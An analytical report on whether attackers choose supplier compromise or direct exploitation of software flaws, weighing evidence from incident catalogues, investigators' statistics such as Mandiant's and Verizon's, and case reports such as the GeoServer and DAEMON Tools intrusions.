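# When Attackers Choose Supply-Chain Compromise over Direct Exploitation: The Empirical Record

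## What are the two routes, and how is a choice between them observed?

Investigators of a computer intrusion usually begin by asking how the intruder first got in, which they call the initial access vector. In direct exploitation, the intruder uses a flaw in software that the target runs, typically on a server or network appliance reachable from the internet. In a supply-chain compromise, the intruder attacks a supplier first and reaches the target through that supplier's product or service. The best-known example came to light in December 2020, when investigators found that intruders had altered network-management software made by the company SolarWinds before its customers downloaded it.

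Attackers have used both routes for well over a decade, and governments, security companies and researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence about them. How much this evidence reveals about attackers' choices depends on what each source counts and what other options the attackers had.

### Entering through a flaw

In July 2024, intruders got into the network of a large US federal agency through GeoServer, a program for publishing map data. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, helped investigate and published an account in September 2025.

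The flaw, made public on 30 June 2024, let anyone who could reach a GeoServer machine over the internet run commands on it without logging in. The intruders scanned the agency's public server with a common web-testing tool, found the flaw, and used it on 11 July. They planted web shells (small scripts that let an outsider control a server through ordinary web requests), tried to guess passwords, and moved on to a web server and then a database server. On 24 July they used the same flaw to enter a second GeoServer machine. The agency had not yet patched it, but CISA's deadline for federal agencies to do so had not passed. Staff missed an alert on 15 July and noticed the intrusion only on 31 July, when their security software flagged a file on the database server. The intruders did not need to attack GeoServer's developers, and anyone can download many of the tools they used.

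A known flaw, or n-day, is a publicly disclosed flaw that attackers can still exploit on systems whose owners have not installed the fix. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the 100 in 2023.

The same flaw can pass from one class to the other. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response business, describes a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software. At least four attacker groups probably exploited it as a zero-day in early 2025. After SAP released a fix in April, six more groups used the flaw against organisations that had not applied the fix.

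### Entering through a supplier

In early May 2026, the Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) found malicious code in the installers of DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disk-image files. Customers had little reason to be suspicious, because the installers came from the vendor's real website and carried the developer's digital signature. Computers use this signature to check who made a program and whether anyone has altered it since it was signed.

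On 27 March, someone registered a web address that closely resembled the vendor's, and the tampering began on 8 April. Each time an infected computer started up, the hidden code sent the computer's name to the look-alike address and could receive a command in return. The usual command was to fetch a small program that sent the attackers the computer's network details, running processes, installed software and language setting. Kaspersky saw several thousand attempted infections in more than 100 countries.

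Only about a dozen machines, in government, scientific, manufacturing and retail organisations in Russia, Belarus and Thailand, also received a backdoor that let the attackers run commands and load more tools. Some of the commands that delivered it contained spelling mistakes that stopped it from starting, which Kaspersky took as a sign that somebody was working by hand. One organisation, an educational institution in Russia, received a more elaborate tool.

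A first-stage implant is the malicious code that every recipient of a tampered product gets, and often it only identifies the machine. A second-stage implant is the fuller tool that the attacker delivers to selected victims. Because only some recipients get the second stage, reach and yield need to be counted separately. Reach is the number of organisations or machines that an attack exposes or infects. Yield is the number that the attacker actually enters and uses, or the value taken from them. In the DAEMON Tools attack, the reach was thousands of machines and the observed yield was about a dozen. Both are probably undercounts, since Kaspersky relied on telemetry from its own products. About 90% of the affected systems did not belong to businesses or other organisations, so much of the reach may have been worthless to the attackers, though Kaspersky could not tell whether they were after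 secrets or money.

A tampered installer reaches only people who download it while it is available. A hijacked update, which an attacker has altered but customers install as genuine, can also reach people who installed a clean copy long before. In January 2026 attackers sent a malicious file through an update server of eScan, an antivirus product. Kaspersky found infection attempts on hundreds of machines, mostly in South Asia.

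Suppliers include anyone who publishes free code for others to reuse. Programmers build much of today's software from such code, which they download as packages from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who takes over the account of a popular package's maintainer can insert malicious code into every project that downloads the next version. An easier method, which requires no break-in, is to upload a new package whose name resembles a popular one and wait for a programmer to mistype or misremember the name.

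### Where the line runs

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counts a case as a supply-chain attack only if it combines at least two attacks, one on a supplier and one on a customer, and the attacker uses the first to carry out the second (ENISA, 2021). The customer may be the final target or another supplier. The US intelligence community's counterintelligence centre adopted the same requirement in ODNI's *Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023).

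The case of Codecov, an American maker of software-testing tools, meets the test because the attackers attacked both the supplier and its customers. They found valid credentials that a configuration mistake had left inside one of Codecov's published software images, and used them to alter a script that customers ran on their own systems. The altered script sent the customers' credentials to the attackers, who used them to access the customers' source code.

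A campaign against users of Centreon, a French monitoring product, was direct exploitation. Over three years, intruders broke into organisations that ran outdated, internet-facing copies of the software, but nobody had compromised Centreon itself. Flaws in suppliers' products are common, and using one against a customer does not make the attack a supply-chain compromise. ENISA excludes look-alike packages on similar grounds, because the attacker has compromised neither an existing package nor the registry.

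The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, uses a different test. Under the codebook for its dataset of incidents, *Breaking Trust*, an incident is a software supply-chain attack if the attacker "accesses and edits software" at some stage of its development, planting malicious code to compromise a target. The codebook places that target "farther up the chain", whereas a conference talk on the same project, also titled *Breaking Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021), places it "down the chain". Both phrases refer to whoever ends up running the altered software, more usually described as downstream of the supplier.

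Under this definition, an attack counts as a supply-chain compromise if somebody tampered with code, while ENISA counts it if somebody attacked a supplier. The two criteria usually agree, but the Mimecast case is an exception. In January 2021 Mimecast, an email-security company, discovered that intruders had obtained a certificate that its customers used to connect to their Microsoft 365 accounts. ENISA counts this case, although the attackers got in with a stolen certificate rather than altered software. The Atlantic Council has a category for look-alike packages, one of several disputed classifications that change the totals.

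A supply-chain compromise can also include direct exploitation. It always begins with an intrusion into the supplier, and the attackers may well have got in by directly exploiting a flaw. In 16% of the 24 supply-chain attacks that ENISA studied, the attackers had used a software flaw against the supplier. In 66%, the supplier did not know how the attackers had got in, or would not say. Going through a supplier therefore does not necessarily spare an attacker the work of exploiting a flaw.

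### The other ways in

Intruders can also get in by methods that belong to neither route. In phishing, the attacker tricks a person into giving up a password or running a malicious program. With stolen credentials, the attacker logs in. Among the 2025 investigations in which Mandiant could identify the initial access vector, exploited flaws were the most common, at 32%. Voice phishing (by telephone) accounted for 11%, stolen credentials for 9% and email phishing for 6%. In another 10%, the intruder used a foothold that a different group had already established.

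These labels describe the last step before entry and can hide what came earlier. Mandiant's stolen-credentials category typically covers cases where the first sign of trouble is an intruder logging in with a valid account. A Codecov customer whose stolen keys surfaced months later could easily be counted in that category, although the theft began at a supplier. Similarly, access taken over from another group may have started with an exploited flaw, a phishing call or something else.

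So a group that exploits a flaw has passed over several alternatives, only one of which is going through a supplier. The share of each route also changes from year to year. Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, and stolen credentials fell from 16% in 2024 to 9% in 2025. One route's share can rise solely because attackers use another less.

### What each kind of evidence counts

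Evidence about these choices comes from incident catalogues, investigators' statistics and case reports.

A catalogue is a list of attacks of one type, which researchers compile mostly from public reports. ENISA's covers January 2020 to early July 2021. The Atlantic Council's longer catalogue grew from 115 entries in 2020 to 250 in 2023, but only 168 of the 250 are attacks, according to its dataset page. The other 82 are disclosures of flaws that could have made such an attack possible. Each entry is one operation or disclosure, however many victims there were. Because researchers code every entry in the same way, a catalogue is useful for comparing who carried out supply-chain attacks, how they spread the code, and what they did with the access. It leaves out phishing and ordinary server break-ins, so it can't be used to calculate what share of intrusions begin with a supplier.

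*Breaking trust*, the Atlantic Council's report on the first edition, describes the entries as "a consistent but not random sample" and draws no conclusions about frequency. It also states that the sample probably omits attacks on some high-value targets and attacks in parts of the world that get less attention from the security industry.

Zero-day counts are the nearest equivalent for direct exploitation, but they count flaws, so a flaw that one government used against one phone counts the same as one that criminals used against hundreds of companies. Charrier and colleagues say their figure of 14 zero-days in edge devices (internet-facing appliances such as firewalls and VPN gateways) is probably too low, because most of these devices cannot run software that detects intruders.

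Investigators' statistics cover all the routes together, so they are the natural place to look for each route's share. Mandiant bases its figures on more than 500,000 hours of work on targeted attacks in 2025. Its sample consists of organisations whose intrusions it investigated, and these are unlikely to be typical. Because the unit is the investigation, a single supplier attack with many victims might appear in the figures dozens of times, or never, depending on whom the victims hired.

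Case reports such as CISA's and Kaspersky's each follow one operation closely. Of the three kinds of evidence, only case reports show timing, order of events and the selection of victims in any detail, but they are incomplete. CISA could not recover most of the files on one of the compromised servers. Kaspersky found Chinese text in the malicious code but did not attribute the attack to a particular group. A case report also exists only if somebody noticed the intrusion, investigated it and was willing to publish.

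Different sources would count the DAEMON Tools operation differently. A catalogue would list it as one entry. Incident responders' statistics might include a handful of investigations, if any of the dozen or so selected victims called for help. Kaspersky counted thousands of attempted infections in its own report. None of these numbers is wrong, but anyone comparing one with a figure for direct exploitation has to check that both count the same thing.

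### From choices to preferences

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, an approach they call revealed preference. To do this, the observer has to know what else was on offer and at what price. If a shopper buys apples when the next stall has pears at the same price, it is reasonable to conclude that she liked apples better, at least that day. But the same purchase would not support that conclusion if the pears had sold out or cost three times as much.

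Observers can usually see which route an attacker took, but not which others the attacker considered or had available. The intruders at the federal agency used a known flaw in a map server. They may have considered compromising a supplier and decided against it, had no access to any supplier, or found the agency by chance while scanning the internet for that flaw. CISA's account is consistent with all three explanations. The SAP flaw raises the same difficulty. The six groups that used it after April 2025 did not necessarily prefer known flaws to zero-days, because any group that learned of the flaw from SAP's announcement could not have used it as a zero-day.

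The effort each route takes is just as hard to observe. An outsider rarely learns how many months an attacker spent getting into a supplier, or how many other suppliers the attacker tried first. Undetected intrusions also distort the comparison, because they are missing from the data and there is no reason to assume that both routes go undetected equally often.

Counting thousands of choices without knowing what options the attackers had makes the count more precise but does not remove these problems. The stronger evidence comes from attackers who demonstrably had both routes open to them at about the same time and took one.

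## Who carries out supply-chain attacks, and against whom?

The Atlantic Council and ENISA have each catalogued supply-chain attacks and tried to identify who was behind them. Both catalogues contain many attacks by state-linked groups, meaning intruders whom governments or researchers attribute to a state or its contractors. These groups' share of the attacks depends on which cases a catalogue includes and how firm an attribution has to be.

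### The Atlantic Council's catalogue

The Atlantic Council began its project in autumn 2019. Its researchers searched by hand for news articles, industry reports and technical write-ups. For each incident they recorded the same details, including whose code the attackers altered, how they altered it, how the altered code reached its users and what it did there. An incident can fall into several categories. For example, an attack that spread through both a hijacked update and phishing emails counts under both, so the percentages for different methods can add up to more than 100.

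The Atlantic Council's *Breaking Trust Database Codebook* (2020) classifies each attacker as a state, a criminal, another party (such as an activist or researcher) or unknown. These entries are often "best guesses", according to the codebook.

| Edition | Entries | Attacks | Disclosures of flaws | Attacks by states, as given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 82 | 33 | 27 |
| 2021 | 161 | 117 | 44 | at least 32 |
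| 2023 | 250 | 168 | 82 | no figure |

*Software supply chain security* (Loomis, Scott and colleagues, 2023) presents the latest edition as an interactive dashboard with downloadable data. The accompanying text gives only totals, and the breakdown by attacker is in the dashboard. The figures for states therefore describe the catalogue as it stood in 2020 and 2021.

The 2020 report attributes 27 of its 115 entries, almost a quarter, to states. But 33 of the 115 are disclosures of flaws, which have no attacker, so states carried out 33% of the 82 actual attacks. For 2021, the Atlantic Council counts at least 32 state attacks out of 117, or about 27%. The catalogue grew by 35 attacks between the two editions, but the number of state attacks grew by only about five. The remaining attacks cannot all be treated as criminal, because some were carried out by unknown parties.

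### What the states did

*Deep impact*, the chapter on states in the Atlantic Council's report, attributes eleven of the 27 attacks in the 2020 edition to China and five to Russia. It attributes three to the United States, counting the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, which is usually put down to the United States and Israel together. North Korea, Iran, India, Egypt and Vietnam account for one each.

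The remaining three date from 2011 and 2012 and are not attributed to any country. The Atlantic Council counted them as probable state attacks because they were so sophisticated and precisely targeted. That is a reasonable guess, but concluding from the catalogue that states carry out the sophisticated attacks is then partly circular. Some of the national attributions are also tentative. The chapter describes CCleaner and ShadowHammer, two attacks on software for ordinary PCs, under China, but their links to Chinese groups are only speculative or "possible".

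Eight of the eleven Chinese attacks used hijacked updates, and eight targeted companies and the people who depended on their products. All eleven stole data or could have done so. In the Kingslayer attack, for example, intruders who probably belonged to the Chinese group APT31 put malicious code into a tool for administrators of Windows networks. The code carried a valid signature and reached customers as a download or an update. The tool's users included universities, military organisations, governments, banks and telecoms companies. Administrators' machines usually have wide access to the rest of a network, so such a tool is a good way into an otherwise well-defended organisation.

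The Chinese attacks peaked in 2017, and the Atlantic Council suggests that the Trump administration's hostility towards China that year may have contributed. Eleven cases over about a decade are too few to support this explanation. The dates are also uncertain, because the coders used the date of discovery whenever they could not establish when an attack started.

In four of the five Russian attacks, the intruders inserted their code into another company's application after gaining access to an account that could edit it. Three of the five involved targets in the energy sector. One of the five was NotPetya, the most destructive of the state operations, which spread from a Ukrainian tax program in 2017.

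All the Russian attacks used more than one means of distribution. In the Dragonfly 2.0 campaign, for example, which ran from 2015 to 2017, the attackers sent phishing emails to energy companies, planted malicious code on websites that the companies' staff visited, and offered fake updates to Adobe's Flash player. They got into the networks of more than twenty companies in the United States and Europe, and in several of them reached the controls that engineers use to operate circuit breakers. The catalogue lists the campaign as a supply-chain attack because of the fake updates, but the attackers used several routes at once, so it is hard to say that they chose the supplier route over the others.

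The other states' attacks had little in common with these. North Korea's single entry is from 25 June 2013, the anniversary of the start of the Korean War. The attackers hijacked the automatic updates of two file-sharing services and used the infected computers to flood South Korean government websites with traffic. A group that researchers link to the United States altered the internal software of hard disks in about 500 machines. The Indian, Egyptian and Vietnamese attackers all put their own malicious apps in an official app store, which ENISA would probably not count as a supply-chain attack. The Egyptian apps were part of a campaign against human rights activists.

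Most of these attributions come from security companies that concentrate on China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Atlantic Council expects its catalogue to understate attacks by other countries, especially developing ones.

### Where criminals appear

Criminals carried out most of the attacks on open-source packages and app stores. In February 2020, two accounts uploaded more than 700 packages to the public registry for the Ruby programming language under names that resembled those of popular packages. Programmers downloaded the malicious packages more than 100,000 times, and the code redirected Bitcoin payments to the attackers. In 2017, a wallpaper app and at least fifty others in Google's app store signed users up for paid services without their consent. People downloaded these apps between one million and 4.2 million times before Google removed them.

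Attacks like these need no access to anyone else's systems, whereas hijacking an update generally requires a developer's account or a code-signing certificate. The Atlantic Council found that update hijackers were generally states or other very capable groups, and that the open-source attacks were usually discovered quickly. In the 2021 edition, a quarter of attacks hit software updates and 24% hit app stores and developers' tools.

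Open-source attacks became more frequent in the catalogue over time, but this may not reflect a change in attackers' behaviour. Herr (2021), who directed the Atlantic Council's project, told a committee of the US Congress in *SolarWinds and Beyond* that it "deserves further study" whether attackers had come to prefer such targets or more people were looking for malicious packages and reporting them.

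### ENISA's 24 incidents

ENISA's catalogue is smaller and stricter, and covers only eighteen months. ENISA attributes more than half of the attacks to "well-known cybercrime groups", but the examples it gives are mostly government spies, along with one extortion gang. Elsewhere it attributes about half to "APT groups", the security industry's term for skilled and persistent intruders, most of whom work for states. Its table of incidents can be used to count states and criminals separately.

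| Attacker named in ENISA's table | Incidents | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups linked to China | 5 | SITA, MonPass, Able Desktop, Vietnam's certification authority, Myanmar's presidential website |
| APT29, linked to Russia | 3 | SolarWinds, Mimecast, SYNNEX |
| Groups linked to North Korea | 2 | Wizvera VeraPort, a messaging app for stock investors |
| Criminals | 2 | Kaseya, Accellion |
| Hacktivists | 1 | Verkada |
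| None | 11 | Codecov, Ledger, Fujitsu and eight others |

State-linked groups therefore account for 10 of the 24 incidents, or 42%, and for 10 of the 13 for which the table lists an attacker. The total could rise to 11 with a case in Ukraine, where somebody uploaded infected documents to a system that government bodies use to exchange files. ENISA lists no attacker for this case in the table but attributes it to "various APT groups" in an annex.

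Other attributions are weaker than the table suggests. Nobody officially attributed the attack on Myanmar's presidential website, but researchers noticed it resembled the work of a Chinese group. In Vietnam, the evidence against two Chinese groups was the attackers' tools. The attribution is weaker still for SITA, which supplies passenger systems to airlines. The evidence against the Chinese group APT41 concerns a separate break-in at Air India, a SITA customer. A security company connected the two break-ins because a computer inside Air India was named SITASERVER4. Without these three cases, the state-linked total falls to seven, of which only two are Chinese.

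The two catalogues do not always attribute the same case in the same way. GoldenSpy was malware inside tax software that companies operating in China had to install. The Atlantic Council discusses it among China's attacks, while ENISA lists it under the software's supplier, Aisino, and names no attacker.

The catalogues are also not independent of each other. *Broken Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) identified seven earlier attacks, probably all by states, that resembled the SolarWinds operation. Three of them are also among ENISA's ten state-linked cases, and the same security company, ESET, brought all three to light. ENISA cites ESET's research for five of its 24 incidents. If ESET had been watching different countries, the list of victims might look quite different.

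### Which suppliers, and which customers

ENISA calls an attack global if the supplier has customers around the world or if the attack might have affected millions of users, and regional if it concerned one country or region or only a handful of users. Seven of the ten state-linked attacks were regional. The two criminal attacks and the hacktivist one were global.

Six of the seven regional attacks took place in Asia. They went through, among others, Mongolia's main issuer of digital certificates, a chat program that Mongolian government agencies use, and the Vietnamese authority whose software citizens and businesses need to sign documents. In the seventh, attackers used SYNNEX, a technology distributor, to reach the US Republican National Committee. Herr observed that the software used in the attacks in Mongolia, Vietnam and South Korea was either widely used, often because the law required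 it, or had extensive control over the machines it ran on.

Spies, then, may choose a supplier because its customers are the right people, even if there are few of them. Extortionists have more reason to want a supplier with many customers, because they can demand money from every victim. The criminals who attacked Kaseya, a maker of remote-management software, used its software to install ransomware on the systems of its customers' clients. ENISA's list includes only three non-state cases, so this difference is suggestive at best. ENISA's categories also describe an attack's reach, so SolarWinds counts as global because of who used its software, regardless of how many of those customers the attackers entered.

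The attackers' immediate target at the supplier was its code in 66% of incidents, its data in 20%, and its internal processes, such as those for issuing updates, in 12%. They ultimately wanted data from customers in 58% of incidents, access to particular people in 16%, and money in 8%.

The figure for data is not a measure of espionage. ENISA puts the attack on users of Accellion's file-transfer product in this category, although the criminals stole the files to extort money from their owners.

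Among suppliers, 66% did not know or would not say how the attackers had got in, while fewer than 9% of customers did not know. ENISA suggests the difference may be because suppliers have poor defences or are reluctant to share what they know. Since 83% of the suppliers were technology companies, a lack of technical staff is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

ENISA's annex lists the way attackers got into the supplier as unknown in seven of the ten state-linked cases and in eight of the eleven cases with no named attacker. It gives three possible methods for SolarWinds without choosing one, and it names a method for each of the three attacks by criminals and hacktivists. An outsider would need the missing information to judge how much work a state has to do to get into a supplier.

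ENISA also forecast four times as many supply-chain attacks in 2021 as in 2020. It had eight incidents from 2020 and sixteen from roughly the first half of 2021, and doubling the sixteen gives the forecast. However, it dated incidents by when they were reported, and judging by the reports it cites, five of the eight from 2020 became public in November or December. That leaves three in the first ten months of the period and 21 in the next eight. The SolarWinds operation came to light in mid-December, and many more people then went looking for such attacks, so the increase could come from more attacks, more attention, or both.

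### The missing comparison group

Both catalogues leave out direct exploitation, apart from a few doubtful entries. They can therefore help to establish what share of the attackers who went through a supplier worked for states, but not what share of state attackers go through a supplier. The second figure is the one that bears on preference, and calculating it requires a count of everything else the same attackers did.

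A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. The 2021 edition includes at least 32 attacks by states, and so at most 85 by everyone else. Suppose that criminals carried out all 85, and that over the same period states made 1,000 intrusions in total and criminals made 100,000. States would then have used a supplier in 3.2% of their intrusions and criminals in less than 0.1%. If each had made 10,000 intrusions instead, the catalogue would be the same, but the figures would be about 0.3% for states and 0.9% for criminals, and criminals would be more inclined to use suppliers.

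Comparisons between countries have the same problem. China's eleven attacks and Russia's five would suggest that China favours supply-chain attacks more than Russia does only if the two countries carried out similar numbers of intrusions overall. If Chinese groups carried out three times as many, a larger share of Russian intrusions would have gone through suppliers.

ENISA nevertheless suggests in its introduction that attackers "may" have moved to suppliers because organisations had improved their own defences. In the final chapter it drops the qualification and writes that as direct attacks become more expensive, "attackers prefer to attack their supply chain". This may be true, but a list of 24 supply-chain attacks is no evidence for it, because showing a shift would require figures for direct attacks as well.

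Excluding direct exploitation also leaves the record of individual attackers incomplete. The Centreon campaign, for example, is missing from ENISA's list, although ENISA attributes it to Sandworm, the Russian group behind NotPetya. The SolarWinds campaign is only partly recorded. The attackers infiltrated more than a hundred organisations, and Herr and colleagues cite a CISA estimate that as many as 30% of the victims were compromised without the use of SolarWinds' software. A catalogue has one entry for the campaign, under the supplier, and none for the other ways the attackers got in.

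A larger catalogue of supply-chain compromises would not supply the missing comparison with other attacks. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of supply-chain defences, uses a dataset of 183 incidents from IQT Labs, part of an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, but these are also all supply-chain compromises. A general catalogue, such as EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, would be a better place to start. It contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, whatever route the attackers took. But it could supply the comparison only for incidents where that route is known, and public reports often leave it out.

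## How many intrusions begin with a supplier?

Most companies that investigate break-ins publish a figure for how many began with an exploited flaw, which the catalogues leave out, but few publish one for how many began with a supplier. Mandiant has published a supplier figure for several years since 2020, though it has changed what the figure covers.

### Mandiant's figures since 2020

In 2025, Mandiant traced 5% of intrusions with a known vector to what it calls third-party compromise, and 32% to exploited flaws. In a third-party compromise, the attacker breaks into one organisation's accounts or infrastructure and uses that access to reach others. This is close to ENISA's test, which requires two linked attacks, although the first organisation could be a business partner rather than a supplier.

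Several of these cases began at companies that sell software as a service (SaaS), which customers use over the internet instead of installing. Attackers broke into these companies, stole keys and access tokens, and used them to enter customers' systems and copy data on a large scale.

Mandiant has a separate label for software supply-chain compromise but doesn't report its share for 2025. It falls within the 13% of cases marked "other", along with password guessing, attacks on website databases and a few more methods. The supplier route as a whole therefore accounts for at least 5% of cases but less than 18%, because the other methods must make up some of the 13%. The smallest category shown separately in Mandiant's chart has 5%, so software supply-chain compromise probably had no more than that, which would put the total at 10% or less.

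| Year of cases | Exploited flaws | Supplier route | Mandiant's label for the supplier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | under 1% | supply chain compromise |
| 2021 | 37% | 17% | supply chain compromise |
| 2022 | 32% | none announced | none |
| 2023 | 38% | about 2% | third-party compromise |
| 2024 | 33% | no separate share | third-party and supply chain compromise, both within "other" (8%) |
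| 2025 | 32% | 5% | third-party compromise, with software supply chain within "other" (13%) |

The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2022* (2022). For 2022, Mandiant (2023) announced shares for exploits and phishing but not for suppliers. The next two rows come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024* (2024) and *M-Trends 2025* (2025).

Under the 2025 labels, an attack like the one on SolarWinds, which spread through a tampered update, would probably count as software supply-chain compromise, not third-party compromise. The 17% for 2021 and the 5% for 2025 may therefore cover largely different kinds of attack, and the drop is not evidence that attackers lost interest in suppliers.

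In 2024 the share was at most 8%, the size of the "other" category. The lower limit can only be estimated, using ransomware cases, which made up 21% of all Mandiant's cases that year. Help Net Security's *Understanding 2024 cyber attack trends* gives Mandiant's breakdown of ransomware cases, in which third-party compromise accounted for 10% and exploited flaws for 21%. If investigators identified the vector as often in ransomware cases as in others, third-party compromises by ransomware groups alone made up about 2% of the total. The ransomware figures also help correct the catalogues, which include few criminals who extort money through a supplier. In the ransomware cases, exploits were only about twice as common as third-party compromise.

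The percentages represent small numbers of cases. Mandiant reports its sample size in hours of work, but its breakdown of cases by industry suggests how many cases there were. Every percentage in the 2025 breakdown matches a whole number of cases if the total was 412, and the 2023 percentages fit a total of 533. In 2024, Mandiant identified the vector in 66% of cases. If the share was similar in the other two years, the rise from 2% in 2023 to 5% in 2025 was from about seven cases to about fourteen. A single break-in at a SaaS company with several affected customers could account for most of that increase.

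The cases with no known vector could also shift the result. Mandiant found that attackers who installed the BRICKSTORM backdoor on network appliances went unnoticed for nearly 400 days in some cases, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. By the time anyone investigates such an intrusion, the evidence of how it began is gone. Long intrusions are typical of espionage, so if spies use suppliers more than criminals do, supplier attacks may make up a larger share of the unexplained third of cases than of the rest. But BRICKSTORM's users target edge devices, which attackers often enter by exploiting a flaw, so the unexplained cases could equally raise the share of direct exploitation.

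Finally, some of the exploits in Mandiant's figures may be the first steps of supply-chain attacks. If an intruder exploits a flaw to enter a software company and then moves on to its customers, the intrusion at the software company counts as an exploit. Technology companies were Mandiant's most frequent clients in 2025, at 17% of investigations.

### The 2021 spike

Supply-chain compromise rose from under 1% of intrusions with a known vector to 17% in 2021, making it the second most common way in, ahead of phishing. Mandiant connected 86% of these supply-chain intrusions to SolarWinds. The other 14% made up about 2.4% of all intrusions with a known vector (0.14 × 17%). Because Mandiant rounded both percentages, the true figure could be between 2.2% and 2.5%.

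The SolarWinds cases also enlarge the total, which lowers the share of every other route. Without them, supply-chain attacks made up about 2.8% of the remaining intrusions and exploited flaws about 43%. By this measure, direct exploitation was unusually common in 2021, and supply-chain attacks were still more common than in 2020, but the increase was far smaller than in the headline figures.

SolarWinds cases made up 14.6% of the intrusions for which Mandiant identified the vector (86% of 17%). Mandiant also reported finding SUNBURST, the malicious code in the SolarWinds update, in 9% of all its investigations, including those where it never identified the vector. The two figures are consistent if Mandiant identified the vector in about 62% of cases, close to the 66% it reported for 2024.

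Even the 17% probably reflects Mandiant's caseload more than intrusions in general, for two reasons. First, Mandiant published its analysis of the SolarWinds attack in December 2020, and worried SolarWinds customers may have been more likely to call it than a competitor. Second, the 2021 figures cover the fifteen months from October 2020, so the previous year's cases ended in September. The tampered updates had gone out that spring, but nobody knew about the attack yet. Some of the apparent change between the two years is therefore a change in what investigators knew to look for.

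All the SolarWinds cases came from one operation, so six out of every seven supply-chain intrusions in Mandiant's figures for the period resulted from a single decision by one group.

Direct exploitation also comes in clusters, but many groups often contribute to each one. After Palo Alto Networks disclosed a flaw in its firewall software in April 2024, Mandiant saw more than a dozen groups exploit it within two weeks. One group had already used it as a zero-day.

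### Other investigators

Palo Alto Networks, which also investigates intrusions, found in *Incident Response by the Numbers* (2024) that attackers got in through software flaws in 38.6% of its 2023 cases, close to Mandiant's 38%. The company describes some of these as attacks on "key parts of the software supply chain", such as Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. But these attacks, like those on Centreon users, were direct exploitation.

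Three more organisations publish figures for exploited flaws. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, investigators and insurers. ENISA's yearly threat landscape relies mainly on public information about incidents in the EU, and the two latest editions are ENISA (2025) and ENISA (2026). CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* covers the EU's own institutions, which CERT-EU helps to defend.

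| Source and period | What the figures count | Exploited flaws | Supplier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, about a year to autumn 2025 | 19,905 data breaches, excluding mistakes and misuse by insiders | 31% | measured separately |
| ENISA, July 2024 to June 2025 | incidents with a known vector, of unstated number | 21.3% | no category |
| ENISA, calendar year 2025 | about 170 cases of unauthorised access with a known vector | 60.4% | no share in the summary |
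| CERT-EU, 2025 | nine significant incidents | seven of the nine | one incident |

Verizon's sample is by far the largest, and in it exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's nineteen years. Phishing accounted for 16%, credential abuse for 13%, and pretexting (inventing a story to win someone's trust) for 6%. Verizon counts a breach only if someone obtained data without permission, so its figures exclude intruders whom the victim stopped before that point.

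Verizon does not single out suppliers as a vector. Its much-quoted 48% figure for third-party involvement is a far broader measure that overlaps with the vectors, so it cannot be compared with Mandiant's 5%.

The mix of victims considerably affects the reported shares. Attackers got in through exploited flaws in 38% of the manufacturing breaches in Verizon's data but only 20% of the healthcare breaches. Two investigators with different clients could therefore report different shares even if the rates within each industry were the same for both.

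Hinton (2026) explains in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact* that the figures in ENISA's 2025 and 2026 editions do not show a trend, because they cover different sets of cases. In the 2025 edition, which counted every kind of vector that ENISA tracked, phishing accounted for about 60% of cases and exploited flaws for 21.3%. In the 2026 edition, whose period overlaps the earlier one by six months, exploited flaws accounted for 60.4%, but that figure covers only unauthorised access, and only the 5.2% of those cases in which ENISA could identify how the intruder got in.

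ENISA recorded 8,257 incidents in 2025, of which 39.5%, or about 3,260, were unauthorised access. It knew the vector in only 5.2% of these, or about 170, and about 100 of those involved an exploited flaw. Hinton argues that the cases with a known vector probably overrepresent exploitation, because investigators can identify a flaw more easily than they can reconstruct a login with a stolen password. This seems right, and supplier compromises could be undercounted for the same reason, since a customer may be unable to see what happened inside its supplier.

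Neither edition's headline figures include a separate share for supplier attacks. The five categories in the 2025 chart (phishing, exploited flaws, botnets, malicious applications and insiders) add up to 100%, so ENISA must have either left out supplier cases or counted them under another heading. In 2026, misconfigured or accidentally exposed systems accounted for 20.7% of the known vectors. If that category does not overlap with exploited flaws, the remaining 18.9%, or about 32 incidents, covers every other way in, and supplier attacks can be only part of it. ENISA still emphasises supply chains in both editions, and its 2026 summary describes attacks on them as a source of "impactful and large-scale incidents".

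CERT-EU's figures are even smaller but come from incidents it handled itself. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in seven of its nine significant incidents in 2025, and two of the seven involved zero-days. One of the nine began when intruders compromised a service provider that had access to an EU body's internal systems. One in nine is 11%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 48%.

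Targeted phishing emails made up 31% of the attempts CERT-EU recorded in 2025, but exploitation caused most of the serious incidents. Attackers may send many phishing emails because each one takes little effort and usually fails, so counting attempts could overstate how much they favour email.

CERT-EU attributed the largest share of activity to groups linked to China, which mainly exploited flaws on a broad scale and compromised supply chains. As a whole, these groups could therefore use either route, but CERT-EU's summary does not show how often they used each, or whether any one group used both.

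### Where the counts agree

Exploited flaws rank first in all of these datasets except ENISA's 2025 edition. Mandiant and Verizon, with very different samples, both put them at about a third of cases for 2025. Sources agree less about suppliers because so few count them, but exploits were well ahead in every year for which Mandiant published both figures. They led supplier compromises by about two to one in 2021, even with SolarWinds included, and by about nineteen to one in 2023. In 2025 the ratio was about six to one, or roughly three to one if software supply-chain compromise accounted for another 5%.

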